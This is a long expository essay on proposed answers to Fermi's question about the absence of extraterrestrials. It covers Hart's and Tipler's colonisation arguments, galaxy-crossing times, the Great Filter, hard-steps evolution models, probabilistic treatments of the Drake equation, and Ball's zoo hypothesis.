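# Proposed answers to Fermi's question: rarity, deliberate avoidance and self-destruction

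## Fermi's question and why the silence needs explaining

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked three colleagues over lunch, "Where is everybody?" The Galaxy has about a hundred billion stars and is roughly ten billion years old, and many of its planets are billions of years older than the Earth. If a few of those planets produced civilisations, the oldest would have had far more time than they needed to spread across the Galaxy. A civilisation here means a species able to build technology detectable across space, together with any machines that outlast it. Yet nobody has confirmed a signal, an artefact or an engineering work from any of them, an absence that astronomers call the Great Silence. Researchers in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) usually call the puzzle "the Fermi paradox", though critics dispute that it is Fermi's and that it is a paradox.

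### A lunch at Los Alamos

The record of the lunch consists of letters written more than thirty years later. In 1984 Eric Jones, who worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in New Mexico, wrote to Fermi's three companions, the physicists Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York. He printed their replies in *Where Is Everybody?*, a 1985 laboratory report.

Konopinski remembered that on the walk to lunch the group discussed flying saucers and a New Yorker cartoon that blamed little green men for the disappearance of the city's public rubbish bins. Fermi called this a very reasonable theory because it explained both the saucer reports and the missing bins. He and Teller then argued about the chance of seeing a material object travel faster than light within ten years, which Teller put at one in a million and Fermi at ten percent. The conversation had moved on to other subjects when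 Fermi suddenly asked, at the table, where everybody was. Everyone laughed because they knew he meant extraterrestrials. York dated the conversation to 1951, but the cartoon appeared on 20 May 1950, and when Konopinski saw it again he was certain the conversation took place that summer.

York, unlike the others, remembered Fermi going on to make a series of estimates (the chance of an Earth-like planet, of life on such a planet, of humans given life, and the likely duration of high technology) and concluding that visitors ought to have come long ago and many times over. York also had the impression that Fermi explained their absence by suggesting that interstellar flight is impossible, that nobody ever thinks it worth the effort, or that technological civilisations die too soon. York was much hazier about that part and advised Jones to discount it.

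### From a question to an argument

The planetary scientist Ian Crawford, in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026), credits David Viewing with the first explicit statement of the paradox, published in 1975. Viewing argued that everything we have learned about our ordinariness implies that others exist, "and yet we do not see them". He allowed two explanations, that intelligent life is much rarer than people think or that someone is deliberately keeping our region of space in its natural state.

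The astrophysicist Michael Hart argued in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975) that the only explanation was that no other intelligent beings exist in the Galaxy. He began from what he called Fact A: "There are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now." This allows for past visits, as long as no visitors stayed. Hart reasoned that if other intelligent beings existed in the Galaxy, they would eventually have achieved space travel and colonised it, as humans colonised the Earth, and so would be here now.

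Hart admitted that the argument is incomplete in this form, and spent most of the paper on the alternatives, which he sorted into four groups.

Physical explanations hold that interstellar travel is infeasible. Hart answered with a fuel calculation. A ship of mass M moving at a tenth of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 0.005 Mc². Fusing a mass F of hydrogen releases about 0.007 Fc², and if a third of that becomes motion, the ship needs 2.14 times its own mass in fuel to reach speed, for a total mass of 3.14 M. Because the ship must also carry the fuel for slowing down, the factor of 3.14 applies twice, which brings the total at departure to about 9.9 M. About nine times the ship's own mass is therefore fuel, an amount Hart thought modest. The trip to Sirius would still take 88 years, but a crew could hibernate, live longer than humans do, or have descendants who complete the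 trip.

According to sociological explanations, other civilisations could have come to Earth but have not, because they prefer contemplation, have blown themselves up, or have set the Earth aside as a wildlife preserve. Hart made the same objection to all of these explanations. Contemplation might explain why the inhabitants of Vega stayed at home in 600,000 BC, but cultures change, so it must also explain why they stayed there in 599,000 BC and at every later date, and why the inhabitants of every other system did the same. An explanation has to hold for nearly every civilisation, since one exception could fill the Galaxy. This is known as the universality requirement.

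Temporal explanations hold that nobody has had time to get here. Hart estimated that a wave of settlement would take less than two million years, in a Galaxy ten billion years old. If the first spacefaring species took about 5,000 times that long to appear, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the second to follow within two million years. The last group of explanations, in which extraterrestrials came and left, still needs a sociological explanation for why nobody else came and stayed.

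In 1980, the physicist Frank Tipler proposed that machines could spread through the Galaxy in place of settlers. A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that lands on an asteroid or moon, mines it, builds copies of itself and sends them on. It is also called a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician who worked out the theory of self-copying machines. Tipler imagined one with roughly human-level intelligence. The main attraction is cost. According to a passage quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), the senders pay for only a few probes, enough to be sure that one copies itself successfully in another system, and the rest of the Galaxy costs them nothing. This greatly weakens the claim that star travel is too expensive to be worth it. Tipler also went further than Hart, concluding that humans are probably the only intelligent species in the universe.

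Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, traced the first appearance of the phrase "Fermi paradox" in print to a 1977 paper discussing Hart. Gray thought both words were wrong. Gray argued that Fermi doubted interstellar travel, not extraterrestrials, so using his name lends a great physicist's authority to an argument he never made. That argument had practical consequences, as Senator William Proxmire cited Tipler when he ended NASA's SETI programme in 1981.

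Gray is right about who published the argument, but Gray's reading of Fermi is less well supported. Gray quotes York's letter from the point where Fermi starts explaining the absence of visitors. This omits the preceding sentence, in which Fermi calculates that visitors should have come many times, and York's advice to discount the explanation. The calculation, which is the part of the memory York trusted, is rather close to the paradox.

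The objection that there is no paradox is stronger. Hart and Tipler argue by reductio: they assume that extraterrestrials exist, derive that they would be here, observe that they are not, and reject the assumption. The argument works only if every intermediate step is true, and Gray lists four that nobody has established: that interstellar travel is feasible, that colonists would fill the Galaxy quickly, that they would settle the Earth, and that they would hold it for millions or billions of years. Gray also questions the observation itself, since two hundred years ago one could have said "they are not here" of dinosaurs.

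A reply, *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016), maintains that the problem remains central to SETI whatever it is called. Both sides can be right. Plausible steps that lead to a false conclusion are not a logical contradiction, but at least one of them must be wrong, and the argument does not show which.

### Nobody here, and nobody seen

The puzzle contains two observations that need separate treatment, because an explanation of one may not explain the other. The first, Fact A, concerns the Earth. *The Great Silence* (Brin, 1983) gave its title to the second, the wider absence of anything else we might detect. A radio signal from a civilisation that never left home would end the Great Silence but would not change Fact A.

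The silence is also only as informative as the searches behind it, which have been short and partial, whereas the case for Fact A barely depends on telescopes. Crawford points out that if anyone had ever taken over the Earth for their own purposes, we would not be here with our evolutionary history intact. The planet is therefore a record of non-interference going back billions of years, while SETI searches cover only decades.

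The Drake equation shows how far apart the two can come. The astronomer Frank Drake drew it up in 1961 to estimate N, the number of civilisations in the Galaxy that are detectable at one time:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, f_p the fraction with planets, and n_e the number of habitable planets in each such system. The next three factors are the fractions of those planets where life arises, where life becomes intelligent, and where intelligent life produces detectable technology. L is the average number of years a civilisation remains detectable.

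The factors before L in the Drake equation multiply to give B, the number of new civilisations per year, so the equation can be written as N = B × L. *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* (2013) derives this by analogy with radioactive decay. If civilisations appear at rate B and disappear at rate N/L, the number alive changes by B − N/L each year and stops changing when N equals BL. The paper notes that L is the length of a civilisation's detectable phase, not its whole life. It also reports how little the equation settled, with early estimates of N ranging from under a hundred to two million.

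N is also only an average. *A Stationary Drake Equation Distribution as a Balance of Birth-Death Processes* (2021) shows that if births are random and lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, the number of civilizations alive at any moment follows a Poisson distribution with mean BL. If that mean is 1, the chance that none exist at a given moment is e⁻¹, or about 37 percent.

Crawford's worked example uses the most generous assumptions available. It sets every factor before L to one, so that a new civilisation appears each year, and assumes that each lasts 1,000 years. There would then be 1,000 civilisations now, or only one for every hundred million stars. The nearest would probably be several thousand light years away, where our searches could easily miss it. Someone who expects life to be common therefore need not be very troubled by the Great Silence.

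But if one civilisation arises each year for ten billion years, the total is ten billion, however long each lasts. About a tenth of all stars would have hosted one. Each must either have failed to reach the Earth or have left it alone. A short lifetime, L, can explain the silence, but it can explain the lack of visitors only if civilisations end before they can launch a probe. The same difficulty remains with much lower numbers. If one civilisation arose every million years and each lasted a million years, the sky would be completely quiet more than a third of the time, but the Galaxy would still have produced 10,000 civilisations.

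The newest claim that the paradox dissolves comes from *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (Spahn and Teufl, 2026), which models planets that move at random between four stages, from no life to a "Space Age" of interstellar signalling. It calculates the chance that a signal from any of them would have reached us during the roughly 65 years in which we could have noticed one. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median chance was below 0.42. It fell below 0.06 when the model assumed that life typically needs about 4.5 billion years to reach the Space Age, as it did on Earth. That is a good reason not to be surprised by the lack of signals. But nobody in the model travels, so it also doesn't explain Hart's Fact A, that no extraterrestrials are on Earth now.

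### How long it takes to cross the Galaxy

Fact A is puzzling only if travellers could have reached Earth in the time available. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a straight flight across it takes a million years at a tenth of the speed of light and ten million years at a hundredth.

Probes that copy themselves must also stop to build. Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, sketched a design that would take about 1,000 years per generation, given a roughly tenfold improvement in the space and manufacturing technology of the time. If each hop covers ten light years, crossing the Galaxy takes 10,000 hops, and the stops add ten million years to the journey. The last row of the table uses the speed of Voyager 1, about 17 kilometres per second, as a lower limit.

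| Speed | Flying | Building | Total | Share of the Galaxy's age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of light speed | 1 million years | 10 million years | 11 million years | 0.1% |
| One hundredth of light speed | 10 million years | 10 million years | 20 million years | 0.2% |
| Voyager 1 | 1.8 billion years | 10 million years | 1.8 billion years | 18% |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Where Are They?* (2008), gives a couple of million years for the faster case and twenty million for the slower. The first figure requires quicker building, with stops of about a century; the second matches the table. The difference hardly matters because Crawford puts the average age of the Galaxy's rocky planets at about seven billion years. That would give a typical civilisation a head start on us of about 2.5 billion years, more than a hundred times as long as the twenty-million-year crossing.

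Distance, rather than manufacturing, limits how quickly self-copying probes could spread through the Galaxy. If each probe makes two successors, 37 rounds of copying are enough to produce more probes than the Galaxy has stars.

Published figures for today's rockets are more doubtful. Tipler's 1980 paper gave less than 300 million years. Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, cut this to 100 million, with probes that need 40,000 years to reach the nearest star. Those two numbers are inconsistent, because covering four light years in 40,000 years means travelling at about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light. At that speed, even a non-stop flight across the Galaxy takes about a billion years. Centauri Dreams reports the astronomer Jason Wright's estimate that a wave of probes at Voyager-like speeds would reach every star within two billion years. That agrees with the table and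 is still shorter than the average head start, though only a little.

All these calculations assume that the frontier never stalls. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), which extends the argument to other galaxies, defends this simple model but lists among the standing objections that it leaves out whatever slows or stops expansion. The crossing time answers only one of Gray's four doubts, the one about speed. It does not show that anyone would set out, or that their probes would keep copying themselves for ten thousand generations.

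### The Great Filter

In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson argued that a civilisation could spread through space even if most of its members had no interest in leaving. Life on Earth has filled every niche it could reach, and it takes only a few individuals to try a new one. When imperial China closed itself to exploration for a time, competing peoples filled the gap. Hanson expected that in any civilisation whose members are free to act on different opinions, some would leave and end up with most of the territory. They would also visibly change what they settled by taking apart asteroids or surrounding stars with collectors.

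Since nothing out there looks settled, something must stop dead matter from getting that far. Hanson laid out the path as nine steps, without claiming that the list was complete:

1. The right star system, including organic chemicals
2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. Simple single-celled life
4. Complex single-celled life
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Multicellular life
7. Tool-using animals with big brains
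8. Where we are now
9. A colonisation explosion

The Great Filter is the step or steps on this path so improbable that almost nothing gets from the beginning to the end. Hanson counted about a billion trillion stars in the visible universe, and none seems to have produced step nine. The chance per star must therefore be about one in a billion trillion or less. Several less improbable steps could together account for this, since seven steps with a chance of one in a thousand each multiply to the same number.

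An early filter lies before humanity's present stage and a late filter after it. Biologists had plausible accounts of how each past step happened, and technological optimists had one for the last step, which is still to come. Hanson argued that these accounts cannot all be right, and it matters a great deal to humanity which of them is wrong.

Hanson and Bostrom define the filter differently, which can cause confusion. Hanson's filter prevents the emergence of civilisations that spread through space, while Bostrom's prevents the emergence of civilisations that we could observe with our present technology. A species that stayed on one planet for a billion years would add to N in the Drake equation if it remained detectable, but it would not have passed Hanson's filter. Both definitions assume that a sky that looks empty is empty, so someone who thinks that civilisations are hiding does not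 need a filter to explain the silence.

### Four kinds of answer

Hart sorted the proposed answers into four groups that reflect what he wanted to refute. His sociological group includes both a civilisation that bombed itself to extinction and one that leaves Earth alone as a nature reserve. *Solving Fermi's Paradox*, Forgan's book-length survey, uses three classes: Rare Earth, Catastrophist and Uncommunicative. The Uncommunicative class is broad enough to include both civilisations that deliberately avoid contact with us and explorers who never got this far. These should be separate classes, making four in all, because deliberate avoidance requires a policy and failing to reach us does not.

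| Answer | Civilisations so far | Why nobody is here | Why nobody is seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Very few, or only us | There was nobody to come | There is nobody to see |
| Avoiding | Possibly many | They choose to keep away | They conceal themselves |
| Dead | Possibly many, all brief | They died before they spread | Hardly any are alive at once |
| Present but unnoticed | Possibly many | They stayed at home, or spread too slowly | Their traces are faint, or we have not looked properly |

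In terms of N = BL, the first answer makes B tiny and the third makes L tiny. The second and fourth can leave both numbers large, and explain the silence by what civilisations do or by what we can detect. The answers can also be combined. If few civilisations arise, and those that do are short-lived and reluctant to travel, none of the three factors needs to be extreme.

Crawford thinks the list reduces to two answers, "the zoo hypothesis or nothing", where "nothing" means that civilisations have been very rare throughout the Galaxy's history. He also doubts the zoo hypothesis, because he sees no reason why many independent civilisations would all follow the same rules. He suspects that one or more of the biological steps is very unlikely.

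## The view that other civilisations are very rare or absent

If almost no planet ever produces a civilisation, that alone explains both Fact A and the Great Silence. This explanation also meets the universality requirement without assuming anything about how other civilisations behave, because a civilisation that never arose cannot be an exception.

This view requires the chance of a civilisation arising around any given star to be very small. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, report that estimates of the share of stars with planets are converging on 100%. Advocates of the "Rare Earth" argument think that few planets have everything life needs, but rocky planets at a suitable distance from their stars do not seem to be scarce. The strongest case for rarity is therefore that the biological steps are unlikely, though nobody can yet calculate the odds of any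 of the main ones.

### Why our own existence proves little

Bostrom argues that we cannot infer that life and intelligence have probably arisen on many planets from the fact that they arose on the one we have studied closely. He says this inference overlooks an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some places contain anyone to observe them. Every observer will find that intelligent life arose on their own planet, whether it arises on a large share of suitable planets or on one in a million billion. Finding it on ours therefore cannot favour either hypothesis.

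*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (Kipping and Lewis, 2024) shows that we can safely treat our surroundings as typical only in respects that did not help to produce us. Judging from the Earth alone, we might guess that most planets have liquid water on their surface. That guess is wrong, and we probably could not have arisen on a planet without water. We might also guess from Neptune that planets of its size are common. This is correct, and Neptune seems to have had little to do with our being here.

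If there are N suitable planets and each has a chance p of producing observers, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) argue in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* that our existence supports each value of p in proportion to this chance. With a million planets, the chance is practically 1 whether p is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand, but it falls to 63 percent if p is one in a million and to 0.1 percent if p is one in a billion. Our existence is therefore evidence against values of p far below 1/N, but it does not help us choose among the rest. The more suitable planets there are, the fewer values of p our existence rules out.

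The case for rarity depends on a rule of reasoning that philosophers still dispute. This rule, the self-sampling assumption, treats you as a random member of the observers who actually exist, and Brewer and colleagues use a version of it. A rival rule, the self-indication assumption, also favours hypotheses with more observers, because they offer more chances for you to exist. Anyone who accepts it should take their own existence as strong evidence that observers are common. Brewer and colleagues apply a closely related rule to someone who starts with no idea of even the order of magnitude of the chance of life. Without having looked at any other planet, that person ends up 99.9 percent sure that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. Brewer and colleagues think a rule with that result must be wrong.

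A better argument for common life is that it began early here, within a few hundred million years of the Earth becoming habitable. Bostrom quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan: "as soon as conditions permit, up it pops!" But the same selection effect weakens this evidence, since life had to start before we could be here to date it. Suppose that life starts at a constant rate of λ times per billion years, that it started here after 0.5 billion years, and that we are looking back after 4.5 billion. Brewer and colleagues give the support that this date lends to a rate λ as

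λe^(−0.5λ) / (1 − e^(−4.5λ))

The formula gives 0.74 for the best-fitting rate, about two starts per billion years, and levels off at 1/4.5, or 0.22, as the rate λ approaches zero. The early start therefore favours the best-fitting rate over an extremely small one by a factor of only about 3.3. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) credits Spiegel and Turner with the same conclusion, that what you believe about the origin of life after learning when it began depends mostly on what you believed before.

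### Which steps look hard

Bostrom proposes two criteria for a step towards intelligent life that is improbable enough to explain why other civilisations are rare or absent: it happened only once, and it took a very long time even after its preconditions were in place. Sight, flight and limbs each evolved several times, so they don't meet the first criterion. Four steps come up most often in this debate.

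| Step | Did it happen only once? | How long did it take? |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | All known life shares one ancestor | Up to several hundred million years after the Earth cooled |
| Complex cells, which have a nucleus | All of them share one ancestor | About 1.8 billion years after simple cells |
| Intelligence | Apes, crows and octopuses all use tools | Brains grew fairly steadily in both mammals and birds over 65 million years |
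| Advanced technology | Only in humans | Very little time after *Homo erectus* |

The origin of life and the origin of complex cells are the best candidates for the step that makes civilisations rare. Nobody has observed life starting from non-living matter, and when Bostrom wrote in 2008, laboratory attempts to reproduce it had produced little more than a few simple amino acids. Intelligence and technology are weaker candidates, though Hanson notes that many biologists suspect toolmaking on the human scale was an accident, because it has appeared only once among a great many animal lineages.

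Other lists of hard steps are longer. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, surveyed the published lists and found five steps that were most often proposed: the origins of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) concentrates on the genetic code and symbolic language, which are close to the two steps the physicist Brandon Carter named when he started this line of argument in 1983.

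### Five locks and one hour

Observers appeared on Earth after nearly five billion years, and the Sun's stable life is about ten billion. Carter noted that these times agree within a factor of about two, although the pace of evolution and the burning of the Sun seem unrelated. If evolution typically needed much less time to produce observers than the Sun allows, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it typically needed about the same time, the agreement would be a fluke. Carter preferred a third possibility, that evolution typically needs far longer than any star allows. Observers would then be very rare, because most planets would run out of time. The few planets that succeeded would do so within the time available, often late in it, so the two times would roughly agree.

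A hard step, in Carter's sense, is one that is expected to take much longer than the time available. To illustrate how such steps behave, Hanson imagines a lock-picker who has one hour to open five locks in order by trial and error. The locks have one to five dials of ten digits each, so each lock takes on average ten times as long as the one before. The last column covers only the rare hours in which all five locks open.

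| Lock | Expected time (hours) | Average time when all five open (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | | 0.24 |

The five-dial lock takes 100 hours to open on average and the four-dial lock takes ten, yet in the successful hours they take about the same time. The chance that the five-dial lock opens in any given minute is tiny and barely changes over the hour. If it does open within the hour, it is therefore about equally likely to open in any minute, and the same is true of the four-dial lock.

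A lock with success rate f opens at time t with probability density fe^(−ft), which is close to f as long as ft is small. For several hard locks, these densities multiply to a constant, f₁ × f₂ × f₃ and so on, which does not depend on how the hour is divided among them. Among successful attempts, every division of the hour is therefore equally likely, and each hard lock takes the same share on average. The locks' difficulty has almost no effect on the timing of a success, although it determines how often the lock-picker succeeds, which in this example is roughly once in ten thousand attempts.

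On average, then, each of n hard steps in a window of length W takes W/(n + 1), and the same amount of time is left over at the end. Carter assumed that the window was the Sun's ten-billion-year lifetime. About half of that remains, which fits one hard step, though he allowed one or two. Later models of the Earth suggest that heat or a shortage of carbon dioxide will kill most of the biosphere in 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. The lower figure makes the window about 5.6 billion years and fits five steps, while the higher one fits two or three. Carter revised his count upwards in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Hanson counted seven to nine steps from gaps in the fossil record and predicted that only about 0.3 billion years remained, which now looks too short.

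The model also allows life to have started quickly even if its origin was a hard step. With five hard steps in 5.6 billion years, any given step has a 31 percent chance of taking 0.4 billion years or less. But the model makes Bostrom's second mark less useful. A long delay can distinguish hard steps from easy ones, but the 1.8 billion years before complex cells could fit a step that is ten times too slow for a typical planet or one that is ten billion times too slow.

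Hanson adds two steps to nine biological ones: the right kind of star system at the start and survival at the end. These eleven steps could make up the whole Great Filter if one case in a hundred passed each step.

### Whether the Earth set the pace

Carter could think of nothing that would have delayed evolution for billions of years if it was able to produce humans quickly. Mills and colleagues answer that humans came late because the Earth was not fit for them earlier. They say geologists can think of several causes for the delay, and that the best documented is a lack of oxygen. The air contained almost no oxygen until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago. Complex cells and animals need some, so they probably could not have appeared in the first half of the Earth's history. People need more than half of today's level to live permanently in a place, and open fires need nearly nine tenths. Oxygen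 settled at such levels only about 400 million years ago, when 91 percent of the Earth's history to date had passed.

Mills and colleagues also doubt that a step was a stroke of luck just because it seems to have happened only once. It may have happened several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out. Plants and algae owe their chloroplasts to a bacterium that one of their ancestors absorbed more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a unique event, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing with a different bacterium only about 100 million years ago. Three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about them.

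Alternatively, the first lineage to take a step may prevent others from following by occupying all the available territory or changing the conditions that made the step possible. For instance, the oxygen from photosynthesis destroyed the kind of atmosphere in which life began.

These arguments weaken the hard-steps model but do not refute it, and Mills and colleagues do not claim that they do. A lack of oxygen explains why animals did not appear in the first half of the Earth's history, but by some estimates there was enough oxygen for them hundreds of millions of years before their first fossils. Oxygen levels cannot explain when life or photosynthesis began, so for these Mills and colleagues turn to less certain factors, such as the temperature of the early seas. The rise of oxygen may itself have been improbable. In that case, as they accept, the hard steps would be geological instead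 of biological, and civilisations would still be rare.

Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, conceding that each known transition might have waited for the right conditions. He mainly objected that the alternative leaves an empty universe unexplained. If every step up to our stage is likely given enough time, old Earth-like planets should often have produced civilisations, and Mills and colleagues do predict that technosignatures will be common on them. Someone who accepts the premise and still believes the universe is empty must place the obstacle either in conditions that a planet gets only one chance to have, such as its composition, or in something that happens after our stage.

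He also points out that the gaps between the great transitions are roughly equal to each other and to the time the Earth has left. We would expect this if the transitions were hard steps, but on the environmental account it is a coincidence.

The argument from equal gaps is weaker than it looks. The hard-steps model predicts equal average gaps across many successful planets, but on any one planet the gaps should vary widely, with a standard deviation of at least three quarters of the mean by Hanson's own calculation. In Mills and colleagues' list of five candidates, the Earth's gaps average 0.84 billion years with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4, which is more regular than the model would usually produce. The argument from emptiness is better, but it restates Fermi's question. It gives a reason to believe that there is a filter somewhere, without any particular reason to place it in biology.

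### Averages and an empty Galaxy

Sandberg and colleagues ask how surprised we should be by an empty Galaxy, given how little we know about the biology. Users of the Drake equation usually enter a single best guess for each factor, and so treat each guess as certain. If the product is 100 civilisations, an empty Galaxy seems almost impossible.

The average number of civilisations expected in the Galaxy can be large even when there is a good chance that it has none. Suppose that one of two theories is true and that each is equally likely. Under the first, one star in a billion produces a civilisation, which makes 100 in a Galaxy of a hundred billion stars. Under the second, only one star in a million billion does so, and the expected number is 0.0001. The average over both theories is 50 civilisations, almost entirely because of the first theory, but the chance that the Galaxy is empty is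 about one half.

Sandberg and colleagues give an example with nine factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. If every factor has its middle value of 0.1, one star in a billion has a civilisation, the expected number of civilisations in the Galaxy is again 100, and the chance that the Galaxy is empty is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When they instead drew the nine factors at random, the Galaxy was empty 21.45 percent of the time. A factor can be at most twice its middle value but can be many times smaller, so a few small factors are enough to make the product very small.

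They then did the same for the real equation. For most factors they spread their uncertainty evenly over orders of magnitude, for instance between 100 and ten billion years for the lifetime L. For the origin of life, they instead took the typical number of origins per habitable planet to be one, with a standard deviation of fifty orders of magnitude. They chose such a wide range because, they argue, nobody knows how much of a young planet had suitable chemistry, or how large a molecule had to form by chance before natural selection could begin. Each extra part that must form by chance multiplies the odds against life starting.

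The resulting mean is 27 million civilisations in the Galaxy, while the median is 0.32. The next table gives the chance that we are alone, first on these ranges and then after accounting for different kinds of negative evidence. "Alone" here means that the expected number of civilisations is below one for the Galaxy, or low enough to leave the rest of the observable universe empty.

| Evidence | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
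|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation at 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
| None within about 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilisation using most of the starlight of a surveyed galaxy | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has ever settled our region | 99.6% | 85% |

Failed searches for signals barely change the result. The near-certainty in the last row depends on assuming that civilisations spread and that we would know if they had reached us, so it is open to the same doubts as Hart's argument. The 52 percent is more important because it requires no assumption about travel. Sandberg and colleagues also repeated the calculation by drawing each factor at random from other researchers' published estimates instead of from their own ranges. That gave a 30 percent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 10 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

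The main criticism concerns the fifty orders of magnitude. Fodor argues in *The Fermi Paradox has not been dissolved* that the result depends largely on how Sandberg and colleagues model the origin of life, that they use an unusual method without clearly justifying it, and that other reasonable choices give very different answers. Fodor also thinks that multiplying many uncertain numbers, most of them capped at one, is biased towards rarity. This second objection is unconvincing, because the probability of completing a chain of necessary steps is the product of the probabilities of each step.

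The objection about the range is serious. With a standard deviation of fifty orders of magnitude, there is a 42 percent chance that life starts on fewer than one habitable planet in ten billion. With a standard deviation of five, that chance is 2 percent. Sandberg and colleagues show that making life ten orders of magnitude easier has little effect, but that is only because their range is so wide. Their calculation shows that an empty Galaxy is unsurprising to someone that uncertain about chemistry, but not that we should be that uncertain. A second, independent origin of life, on Mars for example, would rule out most of the pessimistic end of the range.

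Other ways of expressing ignorance also suggest that civilisations are rare. In *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016), Brian Lacki gave equal probability to each tenfold increase in the exponent, so that odds between one in 10¹⁰ and one in 10¹⁰⁰ are as likely as odds between one in 10¹⁰⁰ and one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. This needs a lower limit, which Lacki took from the number of possible genomes. The resulting chance that another civilisation exists in the observable universe was about 18 percent, or 47 percent on the most generous assumptions.

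### Crowded or nearly empty

Kipping and Lewis argue that a Galaxy with a moderate number of civilisations would be odd whatever the details of biology. They borrow a thought experiment from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, in which someone drops an unknown chemical into many beakers of water. We would expect it to dissolve in nearly all of them or almost none. It would dissolve in about half only if the small differences between beakers were just enough to tip the result either way. The same reasoning, applied to Earth-like planets, suggests that civilisations arise on almost all of them or hardly any.

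To make this precise, they imagine a fixed number of places, or seats, that a civilisation could occupy. New civilisations appear only in empty seats, and existing ones die out at some rate. Let r be the birth rate per empty seat divided by the death rate per occupied one. When births balance deaths, the occupied fraction is

F = r / (1 + r)

If r is 0.01, about 1 percent of seats are occupied, and if r is 100, about 99 percent are. Only values of r between these give an intermediate fraction. Nobody knows r, even roughly. If every order of magnitude from 10⁻³⁰ to 10³⁰ is equally likely, the chance of an intermediate value is about four in sixty, or 7 percent. The remaining 93 percent is split equally between a nearly full cosmos and a nearly empty one.

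Kipping and Lewis then rule out a full Galaxy, because we see no other civilisations and because the Earth went without one for billions of years. Surveys of 1,000 to 10,000 stars can expect to succeed only if F is well above one in ten thousand. With a full Galaxy ruled out, this requires r to fall within a narrow range, which Kipping and Lewis call a fine-tuning problem. They accept some possible exceptions, including a rapid expansion that has not yet reached us. The argument does not extend to life in general, because a Galaxy full of microbes would be consistent with everything we have observed.

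How narrow that band is depends on how far down the range extends, just as Sandberg and colleagues' result depends on the range's width. If r could not be smaller than 10⁻⁸, the band from 10⁻⁴ to 1 would cover half of the remaining possibilities. Kipping and Lewis correctly answer that we have no evidence for such a limit, but the fine-tuning then comes from our ignorance, not from any measurement.

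"Nearly empty" also covers very different situations. If the Galaxy has a hundred billion seats and r is 10⁻¹⁰, there would be ten civilisations, too few for our surveys to find but enough to raise Hart's question of why none of them has come here. Like N in the Drake equation, r can be small either because civilisations hardly ever arise or because they die quickly.

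## The view that civilisations leave us alone on purpose

The Galaxy could be full of civilisations and still look empty to us if all of them deliberately avoided us. We could then infer nothing from the silence about how easily life starts or how often intelligence evolves. The radio astronomer John Ball proposed this in *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973). He thought that intelligent life might be almost everywhere, and that it had "set us aside as part of a wilderness area or zoo".

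### Ball's zoo

Ball assumed that hardly any other civilisation is at our stage of development, and that some are far behind us while others are millions of years ahead. He thought the backward ones would eventually be "engulfed and destroyed, tamed, or perhaps assimilated" (quoted in Felton, 2022, *The Laboratory Hypothesis*), leaving the most advanced "in some sense, in control of the universe".

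Ball (1985), in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, argued that humans will start cataloguing the Galaxy's living planets as soon as they can, so older civilisations have presumably already done so and found Earth. We would know about them if they had wanted to announce themselves, so they must not have wanted to. Humans do something similar when they set up nature reserves or leave uncontacted peoples alone. Ball wrote that the animals in a perfect zoo would not know they had keepers.

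To explain why other civilisations would leave us alone, Ball cited a 1977 paper by Kuiper and Morris. They argued that complete contact with a superior civilisation would stop our further development, because it could tell us everything we might have discovered ourselves. Ball did not want to be a "perpetual pupil" and thought keeping apart probably suited both sides. He was less worried that contact would destroy us, as it has destroyed many weaker cultures on Earth. Cultures have to be fairly close in development to compete or even exchange ideas, and he doubted that anyone in the Galaxy is close enough to us.

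In a 2004 revision of *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Ball attached less importance to us. Hiding from us takes effort, so anyone who does it must care about us. He leaned towards the view that a few alien scientists study us while everyone else is indifferent, just as the biologist E. O. Wilson knew and cared about a certain army ant and Bill Clinton did not.

The idea that only scientists take an interest in us is easier to believe than a whole Galaxy protecting our privacy, but it explains less. The scientists might hide from us, but the indifferent majority would have no reason to conceal their radio traffic or engineering. Ball suggested that we may be looking at their activity without understanding it, like ants in Manhattan. Most of them would then be going unnoticed without trying to avoid us.

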